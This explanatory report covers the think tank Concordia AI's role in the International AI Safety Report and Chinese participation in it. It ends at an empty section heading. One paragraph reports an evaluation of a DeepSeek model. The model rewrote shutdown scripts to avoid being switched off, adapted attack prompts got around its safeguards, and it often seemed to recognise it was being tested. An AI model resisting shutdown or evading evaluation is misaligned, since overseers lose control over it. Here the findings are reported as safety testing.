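# Concordia AI and the International AI Safety Report

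## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is Concordia AI?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the report. About 30 countries, including China, nominate experts to comment on its drafts, and the British government hosts its secretariat. Concordia AI (安远AI) is an organisation in Beijing that researches AI safety and advises companies and officials on it. One of its employees, Kwan Yee Ng, has been in the writing group for every edition so far.

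### Origin and editions

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio writes that thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations resolved there to set up the review, and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired it. The IPCC reviews published climate research and assesses for governments what is well established and what is not, but does no research of its own. Bengio's team does the same for a field in which much of the literature is only months old.

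The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) took 75 experts six months and was presented to the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. It had 96 contributors and used the project's present name, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Two shorter reports, known as Key Updates, followed in October and November 2025. The second full edition involved over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and came out in February 2026, ahead of the India AI Impact Summit.

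A yearly schedule is slow for a report on AI. Writing on the 2025 report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note at the front, warning that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The Key Updates let the team publish such news between full editions.

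### How a draft becomes the published text

The writing team for the 2026 report had 34 members: Bengio as chair, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most work at universities, research institutes or non-profits. The front matter lists their roles and employers, but not which sections they wrote.

Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then sends a consolidated draft to three sets of readers.

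- The Expert Advisory Panel consists of people whom governments and international bodies nominate. Some are officials and some are not: for the 2025 report Canada chose its Chief Science Advisor, Brazil a university mathematician and computer scientist, and Japan a researcher from Sony.
- The senior advisers are prominent researchers who hold no government nomination. There were 24 for the 2026 report, and they disagree with one another a good deal. Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could escape human control, is on the list, and so is Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype.
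- Companies and civil society organisations also comment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 draft, which means that the leading American developers read and commented on an assessment of their own products.

The panel's role and membership have changed between reports. For the interim report, its members helped shape the scope at the start and later commented on the full draft. The 2026 front matter describes the panel's role as "technical feedback only". The United States nominated a Commerce Department official for the interim and 2025 reports but is not on the 2026 list, which names 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is on all three lists.

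After the review, the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and chair consider the feedback and, in the words of the 2026 front matter, "incorporate it where appropriate". Every edition includes some version of the statement that the independent experts writing it had "full discretion" over its content, so no reviewer from a government, company or university has a veto. The report does not carry the assent of governments as an IPCC summary for policymakers does, because government delegates approve the IPCC summary line by line. A country that "backs" the AI report has nominated someone to comment on it but has not endorsed its findings. Each edition has a disclaimer to this effect, which adds that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text.

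An outsider can only partly check this independence. The British government started the process, holds the copyright and provides much of the secretariat through what is now the AI Security Institute, a state research body. The rest of the secretariat works at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the British government's agreement to the scientists' "complete independence" had been important to him, and there is no sign that the government went back on this. But the front matter names the reviewers without giving their comments, so a reader cannot trace a given sentence to the government, firm or adviser who asked for it. The interim report had a section at the end headed "Differing views", but the contents pages of the two full editions list no such section.

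Announcements by outside organisations sometimes don't distinguish the report's writers from its reviewers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, listed two of its fellows as authors when it announced the latest edition on its website in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026). Scott Singer was in the writing group, but Jane Munga was a senior adviser, which is a reviewer's job. When assessing an organisation's claim to have contributed to the report, it helps to check which list its people are on.

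### What the report covers

The writers make no policy recommendations; Bengio says that the interim report avoids them "as requested". They do assess what is known about each measure that developers and governments could take. The 2026 report has a chapter on risk management, with sections on technical safeguards, open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and making society more resilient. The writers leave the choice of measures to policymakers, who face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but harm may occur while they wait for conclusive data.

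The scope was wide at first. The 2025 report sorted risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, it had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. For 2026 the team kept the three groups but narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts dropped out, and the sections on market concentration and the research gap went as well. Eight risk sections remain:

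- AI-generated content and criminal activity
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- reliability
- loss of control
- labour markets
- human autonomy

Bengio gives two reasons for the change. Uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so careful analysis is most valuable there, and the report should complement, not repeat, the work of the United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The narrower list also happens to be closer to Concordia AI's own work. Concordia AI tests models for severe risks in cyber offence, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and the 2026 report covers all five.

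### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is an "independent social enterprise", according to its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the American interview podcast The Cognitive Revolution. It is not a government body. A social enterprise is roughly an organisation that trades in order to serve a public goal. The term describes an organisation's purpose rather than its legal form, so from the term alone, Concordia AI could be either a company or a non-profit under Chinese law.

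Concordia AI works closely with the state. Tse told the podcast that it takes part in national committees that set AI safety standards and advises government bodies. When the interviewer suggested FAR.AI, an American safety research group, as the nearest Western equivalent, Tse agreed that the two had much in common but said this policy work might be a difference. He also said that the technology and policy worlds are "quite intertwined" in Chinese cities, more so than in the United States. These ties should give Concordia AI's staff a good view of official thinking, and presumably also a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

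One documented source of income is the AI industry. The Chinese developer DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, and the report came out in November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the findings, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto them. Those terms remove the most direct incentive to please a client, but an evaluator that hopes for more commissions still has a weaker one.

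The published results for DeepSeek were mixed. The evaluators found that the model's capabilities were less dangerous than those of the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas, and that it was much safer than its predecessor. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get around its safeguards. Without external guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. The evaluators urge caution about the shutdown figures because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

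Paid evaluation is a fairly small part of what Concordia AI has published. Its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports on Chinese regulation, company practice and diplomacy. In July 2026, Concordia AI announced the latest edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, a survey first published in 2023, and launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks the misuse and loss-of-control risks of leading models over time. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, wrote a framework that developers can use to manage severe risks. Concordia AI also convenes meetings, including a safety forum each July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Bengio spoke at the 2026 forum.

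In *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, Maxwell (2026) relays a Politico report that a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief staff on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Tse and Ng said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of an internationally coordinated slowdown in building more powerful systems. Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same.

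Before founding Concordia AI, Tse moved between Chinese and Western institutions. He started as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a contributor biography from a Singapore conference on AI. By his own account on the podcast, he then became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution.

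Ng is Concordia AI's Head of International AI Governance. The event page for *AI Governance in Singapore*, a panel discussion she moderated, lists that title, which fits Maxwell's description of her in November 2026 as the person who oversees the organisation's international work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile page, *Kwan Yee Ng*, dates from the time of the interim report and still lists her older title, Senior Program Manager.

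According to the same profile, her background is in international relations. She took her first degree in the subject at the London School of Economics and a master's at Peking University, where she later worked with Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of relations with the United States. She held a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in between. At Concordia AI she has managed its dealings with the United Nations and the global AI summits, published research on AI safety in China, and worked on "Track II" dialogues, in which experts from different countries talk without formally representing their governments. Her role in the International AI Safety Report is also unofficial. She is one of its independent writers, not China's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel.

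## What did Concordia AI's staff contribute to the report?

Kwan Yee Ng is the only person any edition of the report lists as a Concordia AI employee. She has been in the writing group for all three editions, but the contributor lists do not show which parts she wrote. Her colleague Brian Tse publicly asked for a change after the interim report was published. Most of that change appeared in the next edition, though it might well have appeared without his request.

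### The record, edition by edition

| Publication | Ng | Concordia AI as an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | In the writing group of 16 | Not in the acknowledgements |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | In the writing group of 28 | Thanked for "support, comments and feedback" |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Not listed | Not in the acknowledgements |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Not listed | Not in the acknowledgements |
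| 2026 report, February 2026 | In the writing group of 24 | Not in the acknowledgements |

Ng is one of only four people from the 16-person writing group of Bengio's interim report who were also in the group for both full editions. The other three are Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute. Most of the turnover came before the 2026 report, when the project also changed its lead writers. The new leads kept Ng on, which suggests that the team valued her work, but we don't know from this how much she wrote. She has not held a senior post on the report. The 2026 edition does not list her among its lead writers, chapter leads or core writers.

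Ng had no listed role in either Key Update. The first update, on AI capabilities and their implications for risk, had a writing group of 16, and the second, on safeguards and risk management, had a writing group of 11. Fifteen of the 24 people in the 2026 writing group, including Ng, worked on neither update, so her absence doesn't suggest a break with the project.

The 2025 report is the only edition that thanks Concordia AI as an organisation. The secretariat names Concordia AI and six individuals under "Special Thanks" in Bengio's front matter. The same page separately lists the civil society organisations and companies that reviewed the draft. Concordia AI is on neither list, so its help was probably less formal than a full review, or of a different kind. The wording of the thanks doesn't show which, because the secretariat used almost the same phrase to thank several British organisations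 in the interim report.

Concordia AI may have been thanked for submitting evidence. For the interim report, Bengio took input from only "a very limited set of civil society organisations" and excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, but his closing note asked both groups to submit evidence for the next edition. Alternatively, Ng may have passed drafts to her colleagues for comment. Neither explanation is documented.

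The much longer 2026 acknowledgements list about 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and about 70 informal reviewers, but not Concordia AI. The front matter mentions Concordia AI only as Ng's employer.

### What did Ng write?

The reports do not say who wrote each section. The interim and 2025 reports also carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups". The 2026 report weakens this slightly to "does not necessarily represent". A reader therefore can't assume that Ng wrote a sentence about Chinese regulation, or even that she agrees with it.

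Members of the writing group seem to work on particular sections. The University of Cambridge announced that one of its PhD students, Tiancheng Hu, was a "Section Writer" for the 2026 report and co-authored the section on current capabilities. Hu is in the same writing group as Ng. The 2025 list also labels one member, Elizabeth Seger, a "generalist writer", which suggests that not everyone worked on everything. So Ng probably had one or two sections of her own, and she or Concordia AI could easily say which.

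Ng's biographies and talks do not specify what she contributed to the report. The profile by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls her "a writer" for the report and names no section. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast episode released shortly before the interim report, is about Concordia AI's own survey of the field in China. The host, Wendell Wallach, introduces her as part of the writing team, then asks what would most surprise Western listeners about AI safety in China. Ng begins by citing the claim, common after the launch of ChatGPT, that China does not care about AI risks and is unlikely to act on them.

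Ng gave the talk *AI Policy in China* (2024) at a FAR.AI event while the 2025 report was being prepared. She did not mention the report, but the talk gives a good idea of what she could offer its writers. She explained that Chinese developers must register their generative AI services with the government and assess the safety of those services themselves. These rules were mainly about social stability and data security, but Ng argued that regulators could use the same system for severe risks, for example by requiring developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

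Ng also followed documents that few people outside China read. In February 2024 TC260, an official technical standards committee, advised developers to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks or in biological or chemical weapons. Ng noted that the committee had set no concrete tests for these risks and that the first draft of the resulting national standard, in May, left them out. The committee addressed them again in September in a broader safety framework. In July 2024 a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, which Ng considered one of the strongest public signals of the leadership's concern.

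Ng's background is in international relations and policy. If the team gave writers the subjects they knew best, my guess is that she is more likely to have worked on governance and risk management than on subjects like biology or model training.

### Tse's request on chemistry

One suggestion from Concordia AI can be traced publicly, although it came from Tse, not Ng. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and Tse spoke in a session for ministers. The interim report and its next steps were on the agenda.

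According to Concordia AI's published transcript, Tse spoke mainly about "red lines", meaning AI risks that the international community may find intolerable. He wanted countries to define these lines, test AI systems continuously for signs of approaching them, and agree in advance on what to do if a system got too close. He started from the interim report, quoting its conclusion that the future of general-purpose AI is "remarkably uncertain". He also echoed its argument that the precautionary principle implies "an urgent need to broker consensus" and applied it to red lines.

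Tse then asked the writers to add "chemistry and other safety-critical scientific domains" to the report's section on dual-use science, meaning science that can be used for good or harm. The section covered only the misuse of biology.

His description of the section was fair, if a little too strong. Section 4.1.4 ("Dual use science risks") of Bengio's interim report does note that specialised AI tools can generate plausible new toxic molecules, and that laboratories can already automate some chemical synthesis. But it assesses only biological misuse. The report acknowledges this gap and attributes it to "insufficient scientific work" on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

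Tse's speech partly answered that reason. He told the ministers that several academic laboratories in China were studying the dual-use potential of AI in chemistry and biology, and the transcript cites two papers as examples. One came from researchers at Microsoft Research Asia, the University of Science and Technology of China and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The other came from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Yale and Mila, Bengio's institute. Two papers are not many, but they show that work on the wider question had begun.

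The corresponding section of the 2025 report, 2.1.4, has the title "Biological and chemical attacks". Bengio now treats the development of chemical and biological weapons as parallel processes and considers where AI could help at each stage. Several of the points about chemistry are specific:

- General-purpose AI can help people get around controls on dangerous chemicals and their ingredients.
- Researchers have taken AI tools meant to make molecules less toxic and used them to make molecules more toxic.
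- AI-written laboratory instructions often leave out safety information, such as a warning that a step produces something explosive.
- Risk assessments often concentrate on pandemics and overlook the spread of chemical weapons, which an international convention bans.

Most of the section's evidence is still about biology. Its chart of AI progress tracks six tasks for language models, all about biological weapons. The most striking results come from tests of OpenAI's o1 model, in which experts preferred the model's plans for producing biological threats to plans by people with PhDs 72% of the time. The section has no comparable result for chemical weapons.

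The "other" sciences in Tse's request received much less coverage. The 2025 report gives nuclear and radiological weapons a few sentences, on the grounds that the necessary materials are hard to obtain, and warns against letting AI systems take part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It lists nanotechnology, navigation systems, and autonomous robots and drones as further dual-use concerns but describes their military uses as "beyond the scope of this report". The 2026 edition still covers biology and chemistry together, under the milder title "Biological and chemical risks".

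The report took up the first half of Tse's request and largely passed over the second. His speech could have caused the change. He made the request more than six months before the writing of the 2025 report ended, in a session about the report's future, and he had a colleague in the writing group. The secretariat later thanked his organisation for its comments. The evidence on chemistry had not changed much, and the interim report already mentioned tools for designing toxic molecules, so the decision to cover chemical weapons properly looks at least partly like an editorial choice, which a request could influence.

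There are good reasons to expect the change even without Tse's request. The interim report had identified the gap, and Bengio had promised that the next edition would draw on a larger body of research. Thirteen new writers joined the group for the 2025 report, and dozens of officials, advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on it. Any of them could have asked for chemistry, which people who work on weapons risks routinely group with biology. China's TC260 had put the two side by side three months before Tse spoke. The half of his request that succeeded was also the more conventional half. The case for his influence would be much stronger if the 2025 report had added a less common subject that only he had raised.

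There is better evidence for a change that Ireland requested. In the "Differing views" section of the interim report, Bengio recorded that Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, considered the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, a news article about the report, Seoighe has since said that the team addressed Ireland's human rights objections in later versions. This is only one side's account, but it connects the request to the change. Any disagreement Tse had could not have been recorded in the "Differing views" section, which was open only to panel members.

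Tse's request probably contributed somewhat to a change that was already likely. Crediting him with more would require a draft, a reviewer's comment or a statement from someone on the writing team.

### A larger role in the Singapore Consensus

Concordia AI has a more prominent documented role in a related project, the *Singapore Consensus*, which sets out priorities for AI safety research based on scientific meetings that Singapore organises. The eight-member planning committee for the first version (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) included nobody from Concordia AI. Ng took part in the conference that April, and its website lists her as a contributor.

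Four members of Concordia AI's staff had named roles in the second version, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July 2026. Tse was on the 14-member steering committee, and Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers. Ng was a writing coordinator, and she and Jonathan Lee worked in the secretariat. The contributor list does not assign passages to people here either, but a lead writer would normally work on the whole text, and a steering committee would normally help set its direction. No one from Concordia AI has been a lead writer or steering committee member for the International AI Safety Report.

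The *Singapore Consensus* calls itself an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report. The report assesses what researchers know, and the consensus sets out what they should study next. Many of the same people work on both. Bengio was on the steering committee in Singapore, and Galeev's two fellow lead writers were Casper, one of three people besides Ng who have been in the report's writing group for every edition, and Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the interim and 2025 reports. Ng's years on the report may have helped Concordia AI win these roles, but Tse also knew many of the people involved, and Singapore had its own reasons to want a Chinese partner for a project meant to bring rival AI powers together.

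## How did Chinese evidence and views enter the report?

Four people from mainland Chinese institutions have worked on all three editions. Yi Zeng is the Chinese government's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng is a writer. Across the three editions, only one mainland company appears among the reviewers. A good deal of the evidence on capabilities comes from Chinese AI models, but the 2026 report's risk management chapter covers Chinese company pledges and official guidance in only a few sentences.

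### Who took part

The table below is based on the employers listed in the front matter of the interim, 2025 and 2026 reports by Bengio and colleagues. It therefore leaves out any Chinese researchers who work for employers outside China.

| Role | Interim report, 2024 | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government nominee | Yi Zeng | Yi Zeng | Yi Zeng |
| Senior advisers | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
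| Writing group | Kwan Yee Ng | Kwan Yee Ng | Kwan Yee Ng |
| Company reviewers | No companies took part | Zhipu.ai | None from mainland China |
| *Hong Kong universities (separate)* | Leila Khalatbari (writer), Pascale Fung (senior adviser) | Leila Khalatbari (writer) | None |

Khalatbari and Fung were at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Fung then took a job at Meta. The 2025 report still lists her as a senior adviser, but without a Hong Kong post.

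Yi Zeng, the government nominee, is an AI researcher who has long worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The 2026 front matter lists only the countries on the panel, but the suggested citation at the back of the report names him as a panel member. A conference biography, SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), adds that he is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sits on China's national committee for AI governance and was an expert on the UN's advisory body on AI. He is therefore a scientist with close ties to Chinese policymaking rather than a diplomat.

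Zeng's influence was greatest at the start, when Bengio's panel still helped to shape the report's scope. According to the panel's membership page, its members also "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

Of the four, only Zeng could formally record a disagreement. The report's procedures call for efforts to reach consensus and allow dissenting views to be noted where differences remain (UK government, 2024). The interim report's "Differing views" section names only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. Zeng may have agreed with the draft, already won the changes he wanted, or preferred not to object in public. None of the 30 panel members besides Seoighe and Zeng recorded any dissent either, so we can infer very little from Zeng's silence.

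Two of the senior advisers, Yao and Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Both could comment on drafts, but they were only two of 26 advisers in 2024, 32 in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

Yao and Zhang already knew Bengio, the report's chair, well. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* names all three, along with Stuart Russell, another senior adviser, as founding members of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists discuss severe AI risks. The fifth meeting, in London, dealt with how to stop AI-enabled attacks from harming whole societies.

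Yao and Zhang are eminent scientists who share many of Bengio's concerns, so they are not a cross-section of Chinese AI researchers. The American advisers include a prominent sceptic, Arvind Narayanan, but the report has no obvious Chinese equivalent. Adding a Chinese researcher who thought the severe risks were exaggerated would have broadened the range of Chinese opinion more than adding a third member of the Dialogues.

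Ng is the only one of the four who helps to draft the text; the others can only ask for changes. But some of the material about China may have come from other writers. Scott Singer, who was also in the 2026 writing group, researches Chinese AI policy, and any writer can use translated Chinese documents.

Companies first reviewed the report in 2025. Zhipu.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, was one of the 14. The 2026 reviewers included Naver and LG from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no company from mainland China. The front matter does not indicate whether the team invited one.

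This gap probably matters more than the small number of Chinese advisers. Developers know things they have not published, such as how they test a model before release and which safeguards they tried and dropped. The five leading American developers could correct the 2026 draft on such points, but DeepSeek and Alibaba could not.

At government level, by contrast, China has stayed on the panel and the United States has left it. The change came late. A Commerce Department lawyer was still the American nominee in July 2025, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still described a panel from 30 countries that November. No other country left, and the front matter of the 2026 report gives no reason for the American departure. China gained no formal power from this, since it still had one nominee and no veto. Many of the writers and reviewers still came from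 American institutions.

### What the report says about China

#### Models

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, too late for the main text of that year's report, but Bengio mentions it in the chair's note about OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's model succeeded partly by using more computing power for each problem, which is expensive, and Bengio cites R1 as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down.

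A year later, Chinese models had a much larger place. In the section on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues write that Chinese developers "have become particularly important providers" of them. They give two examples:

- DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- In August 2025, one of Alibaba's Qwen models was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used performance ranking.

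They estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

In the same section, Bengio and colleagues explain why this worries safety researchers. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily than from a closed one, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues also describe the benefits of open models and apply the argument about risk to OpenAI's and Meta's open models as well as to Chinese ones. But the argument applies especially to Chinese companies because they publish so many of the strongest open models.

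#### Company commitments

The 2026 report has one sentence on the safety pledges of 17 Chinese AI companies. It says that the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated the pledges, which came out in December 2024 and were updated in 2025. The next sentence describes the commitments that 16 developers from several countries made at the AI Seoul Summit. Bengio and colleagues do not explain what the Chinese companies promised or whether they have kept their promises.

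*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the alliance is state-backed and that signatories to the pledges include Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Five more companies signed the updated version at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The pledges are voluntary, but a company may find it harder to ignore one made through a state-backed body than one made on its own website.

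The report's most detailed comparison of company practice, a table of 12 Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, includes no Chinese developers. In these frameworks, developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Ten of the 12 companies are North American, and the other two are Naver and G42. The table covers only companies that signed the Seoul commitments, which excludes any that signed only the Chinese pledges.

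The table also leaves out the framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2025, which covers many of the same topics. The two organizations meant it as a model for developers to adopt, so it doesn't show what any company had agreed to do. Even so, a reader who relied on the table would not learn that a Chinese framework of this kind existed.

#### Rules

Bengio and colleagues mention China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 twice. They describe it as guidance on categorising and responding to risks when developing and using AI, and later list it among the year's main developments. It appears alongside guidance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the *Singapore Consensus*, under a heading about voluntary guidance.

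The preceding passage on binding laws gives examples from the European Union, South Korea and California, but none from China. It omits the registration rules that Ng described in her 2024 talk. The omission is defensible, because the passage is about transparency in risk management and those rules mainly serve other purposes. But someone who read only these pages could wrongly conclude that China relies on voluntary measures.

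Ng and Concordia AI follow these documents, so she is a plausible source for the sentences on the pledges and the framework, though nothing in the report confirms that she was.

#### Research and citations

The first 12 references in the 2026 report include Chinese companies' technical reports on Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The interim report had already cited Alibaba's first Qwen report, as its fifth reference. These papers describe how the companies built their models and how well the models perform. They provide good evidence about capabilities but little about what Chinese researchers think of the risks. Bengio and colleagues mark such papers with an asterisk to show that they come from industry.

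The first 268 of the more than 1,400 references in the 2026 report include no Concordia AI publication. This is weak evidence about the whole list, because the references are listed in the order the text cites them, and those on governance come much later.

Bengio and colleagues did cite one document to which Ng contributed, the *Singapore Consensus*. They cite it at least five times in the chapter on risk management, on subjects such as safeguards and monitoring how people use AI. It draws on scientists from many countries, so it conveys Chinese views only in diluted form.

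### Does the report carry a Chinese perspective?

Chinese experts read drafts of the report, and one of them helped write the text. The report reflects Chinese views only in this limited sense, and does not express what China thinks about AI risk.

The Chinese government chose only one of the four contributors, and nominating him did not commit it to the findings. Ministers from Britain, South Korea, France and India have written forewords, mostly as hosts of the AI summits, but no Chinese minister has. Yao and Zhang advise as individuals, Ng works for an organisation with its own aims, and Zhipu.ai has products to sell. There is no reason to expect them all to agree with one another, let alone with the Chinese government.

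Citations are even weaker evidence of a shared view. Bengio and colleagues cite DeepSeek's paper on R1 for its results, which does not show whether DeepSeek accepts their account of the dangers of open-weight models. They also cite the Chinese governance framework without judging whether it works.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, had much wider Chinese participation. Zeng led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The conference began as a state-organised event in China and is now an international organisation based in Beijing. The report's experts and contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, and from state bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Chinese companies are evidently willing to attach their names to an assessment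 of AI risk, at least when a Chinese institution organises it.

Some people were involved in both projects. Zhang contributed to the Chinese-led report, as did Malcolm Murray, who led a chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Ó hÉigeartaigh informally reviewed the 2026 report.

Their assessments of the risks are also fairly similar. The World Internet Conference's writers consider crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing problems. They think catastrophic risks, including loss of control and self-replicating AI, could have far-reaching consequences, but that researchers do not yet understand what would trigger them. Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish harms that are already happening from severe ones that remain uncertain.

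The two reports differ more in their purpose. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. The Chinese-led team rates how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, and found that fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. It then proposes joint work on safety testing, verification, incident reporting, AI agents and open models, as well as help for countries with less capacity. These priorities may show better than the International AI Safety Report what Chinese institutions want from international cooperation, but they aren't an official position either, since the team says its conclusions do not represent any country.

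### Independent scientists or the United Nations?

More Chinese reviewers would improve the evidence, but they would not by themselves make governments accept the findings. The report's critics and supporters disagree about how much governments should be involved.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) set out both sides after a workshop of experts. Ng, Singer and Ó hÉigeartaigh were among its 24 authors, who, according to the paper, do not all agree with every point.

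The main argument for independent scientists is speed. The IPCC needs 195 governments to approve its summary, and a full cycle typically takes five to seven years. An AI report on that schedule would be out of date before it appeared. Governments may also weaken the findings. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise, and forecasts about AI would give negotiators even more to argue over. Scientists who control their own text can publish every year and discuss uncertain scenarios without government approval.

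However, independence from governments has a drawback, because governments that help write a report have a stake in its conclusions and their officials learn about the subject. Pouget and colleagues point out that the British government set the interim report's procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control. Only a few dozen countries took part, and most were rich.

They also warn that a report devoted to the risks of advanced AI may frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. They name China and France as major powers that want to build up their AI industries. On this view, the narrower scope of the 2026 report makes it more useful to specialists but less likely to win the Chinese government's support.

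China's own diplomacy also supports the argument. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported discussions within the UN framework on an international body to govern AI. This preference is about governance rather than scientific reports specifically, but Chinese officials would probably find it easier to act on UN findings than on those of a project that Britain started and still hosts.

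Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write a faster one on advanced AI. If only one were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

There are now two reports. Unlike the IPCC, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works independently of governments, although the General Assembly chooses its members. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientist-led UN process because it might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

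The UN panel has at least been quick. The General Assembly was due to vote on its members on 12 February 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. The preliminary report's 40 authors came from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The panel's speed weakens the claim that a UN process must be slow, though a preliminary report is easier to produce than a detailed annual review.

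Pouget and colleagues wrote that any host for an independent report should at least attract support from the countries most involved in developing advanced AI, and they worried that China might be left out. China has stayed on the International AI Safety Report's panel, but the United States no longer has a nominee, a problem that Pouget and colleagues did not foresee.

The UN may also draw on different Chinese scientists. China Daily (2026) named two Chinese candidates for the UN's panel, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Neither has a listed role in any edition of the International AI Safety Report.

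## How did Concordia AI present the report in China?

Concordia AI's best-documented effort to publicise the report in China was a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, where Bengio presented the interim report's findings. Concordia AI held more forums in 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone presented the full editions there. Chinese readers could also learn about the report from sources with no known link to Concordia AI, including an executive summary in Chinese on the British government's website and a commentary from Fudan University. It is hard to tell whether any of this changed what Chinese companies or officials do.

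### The 2024 forum

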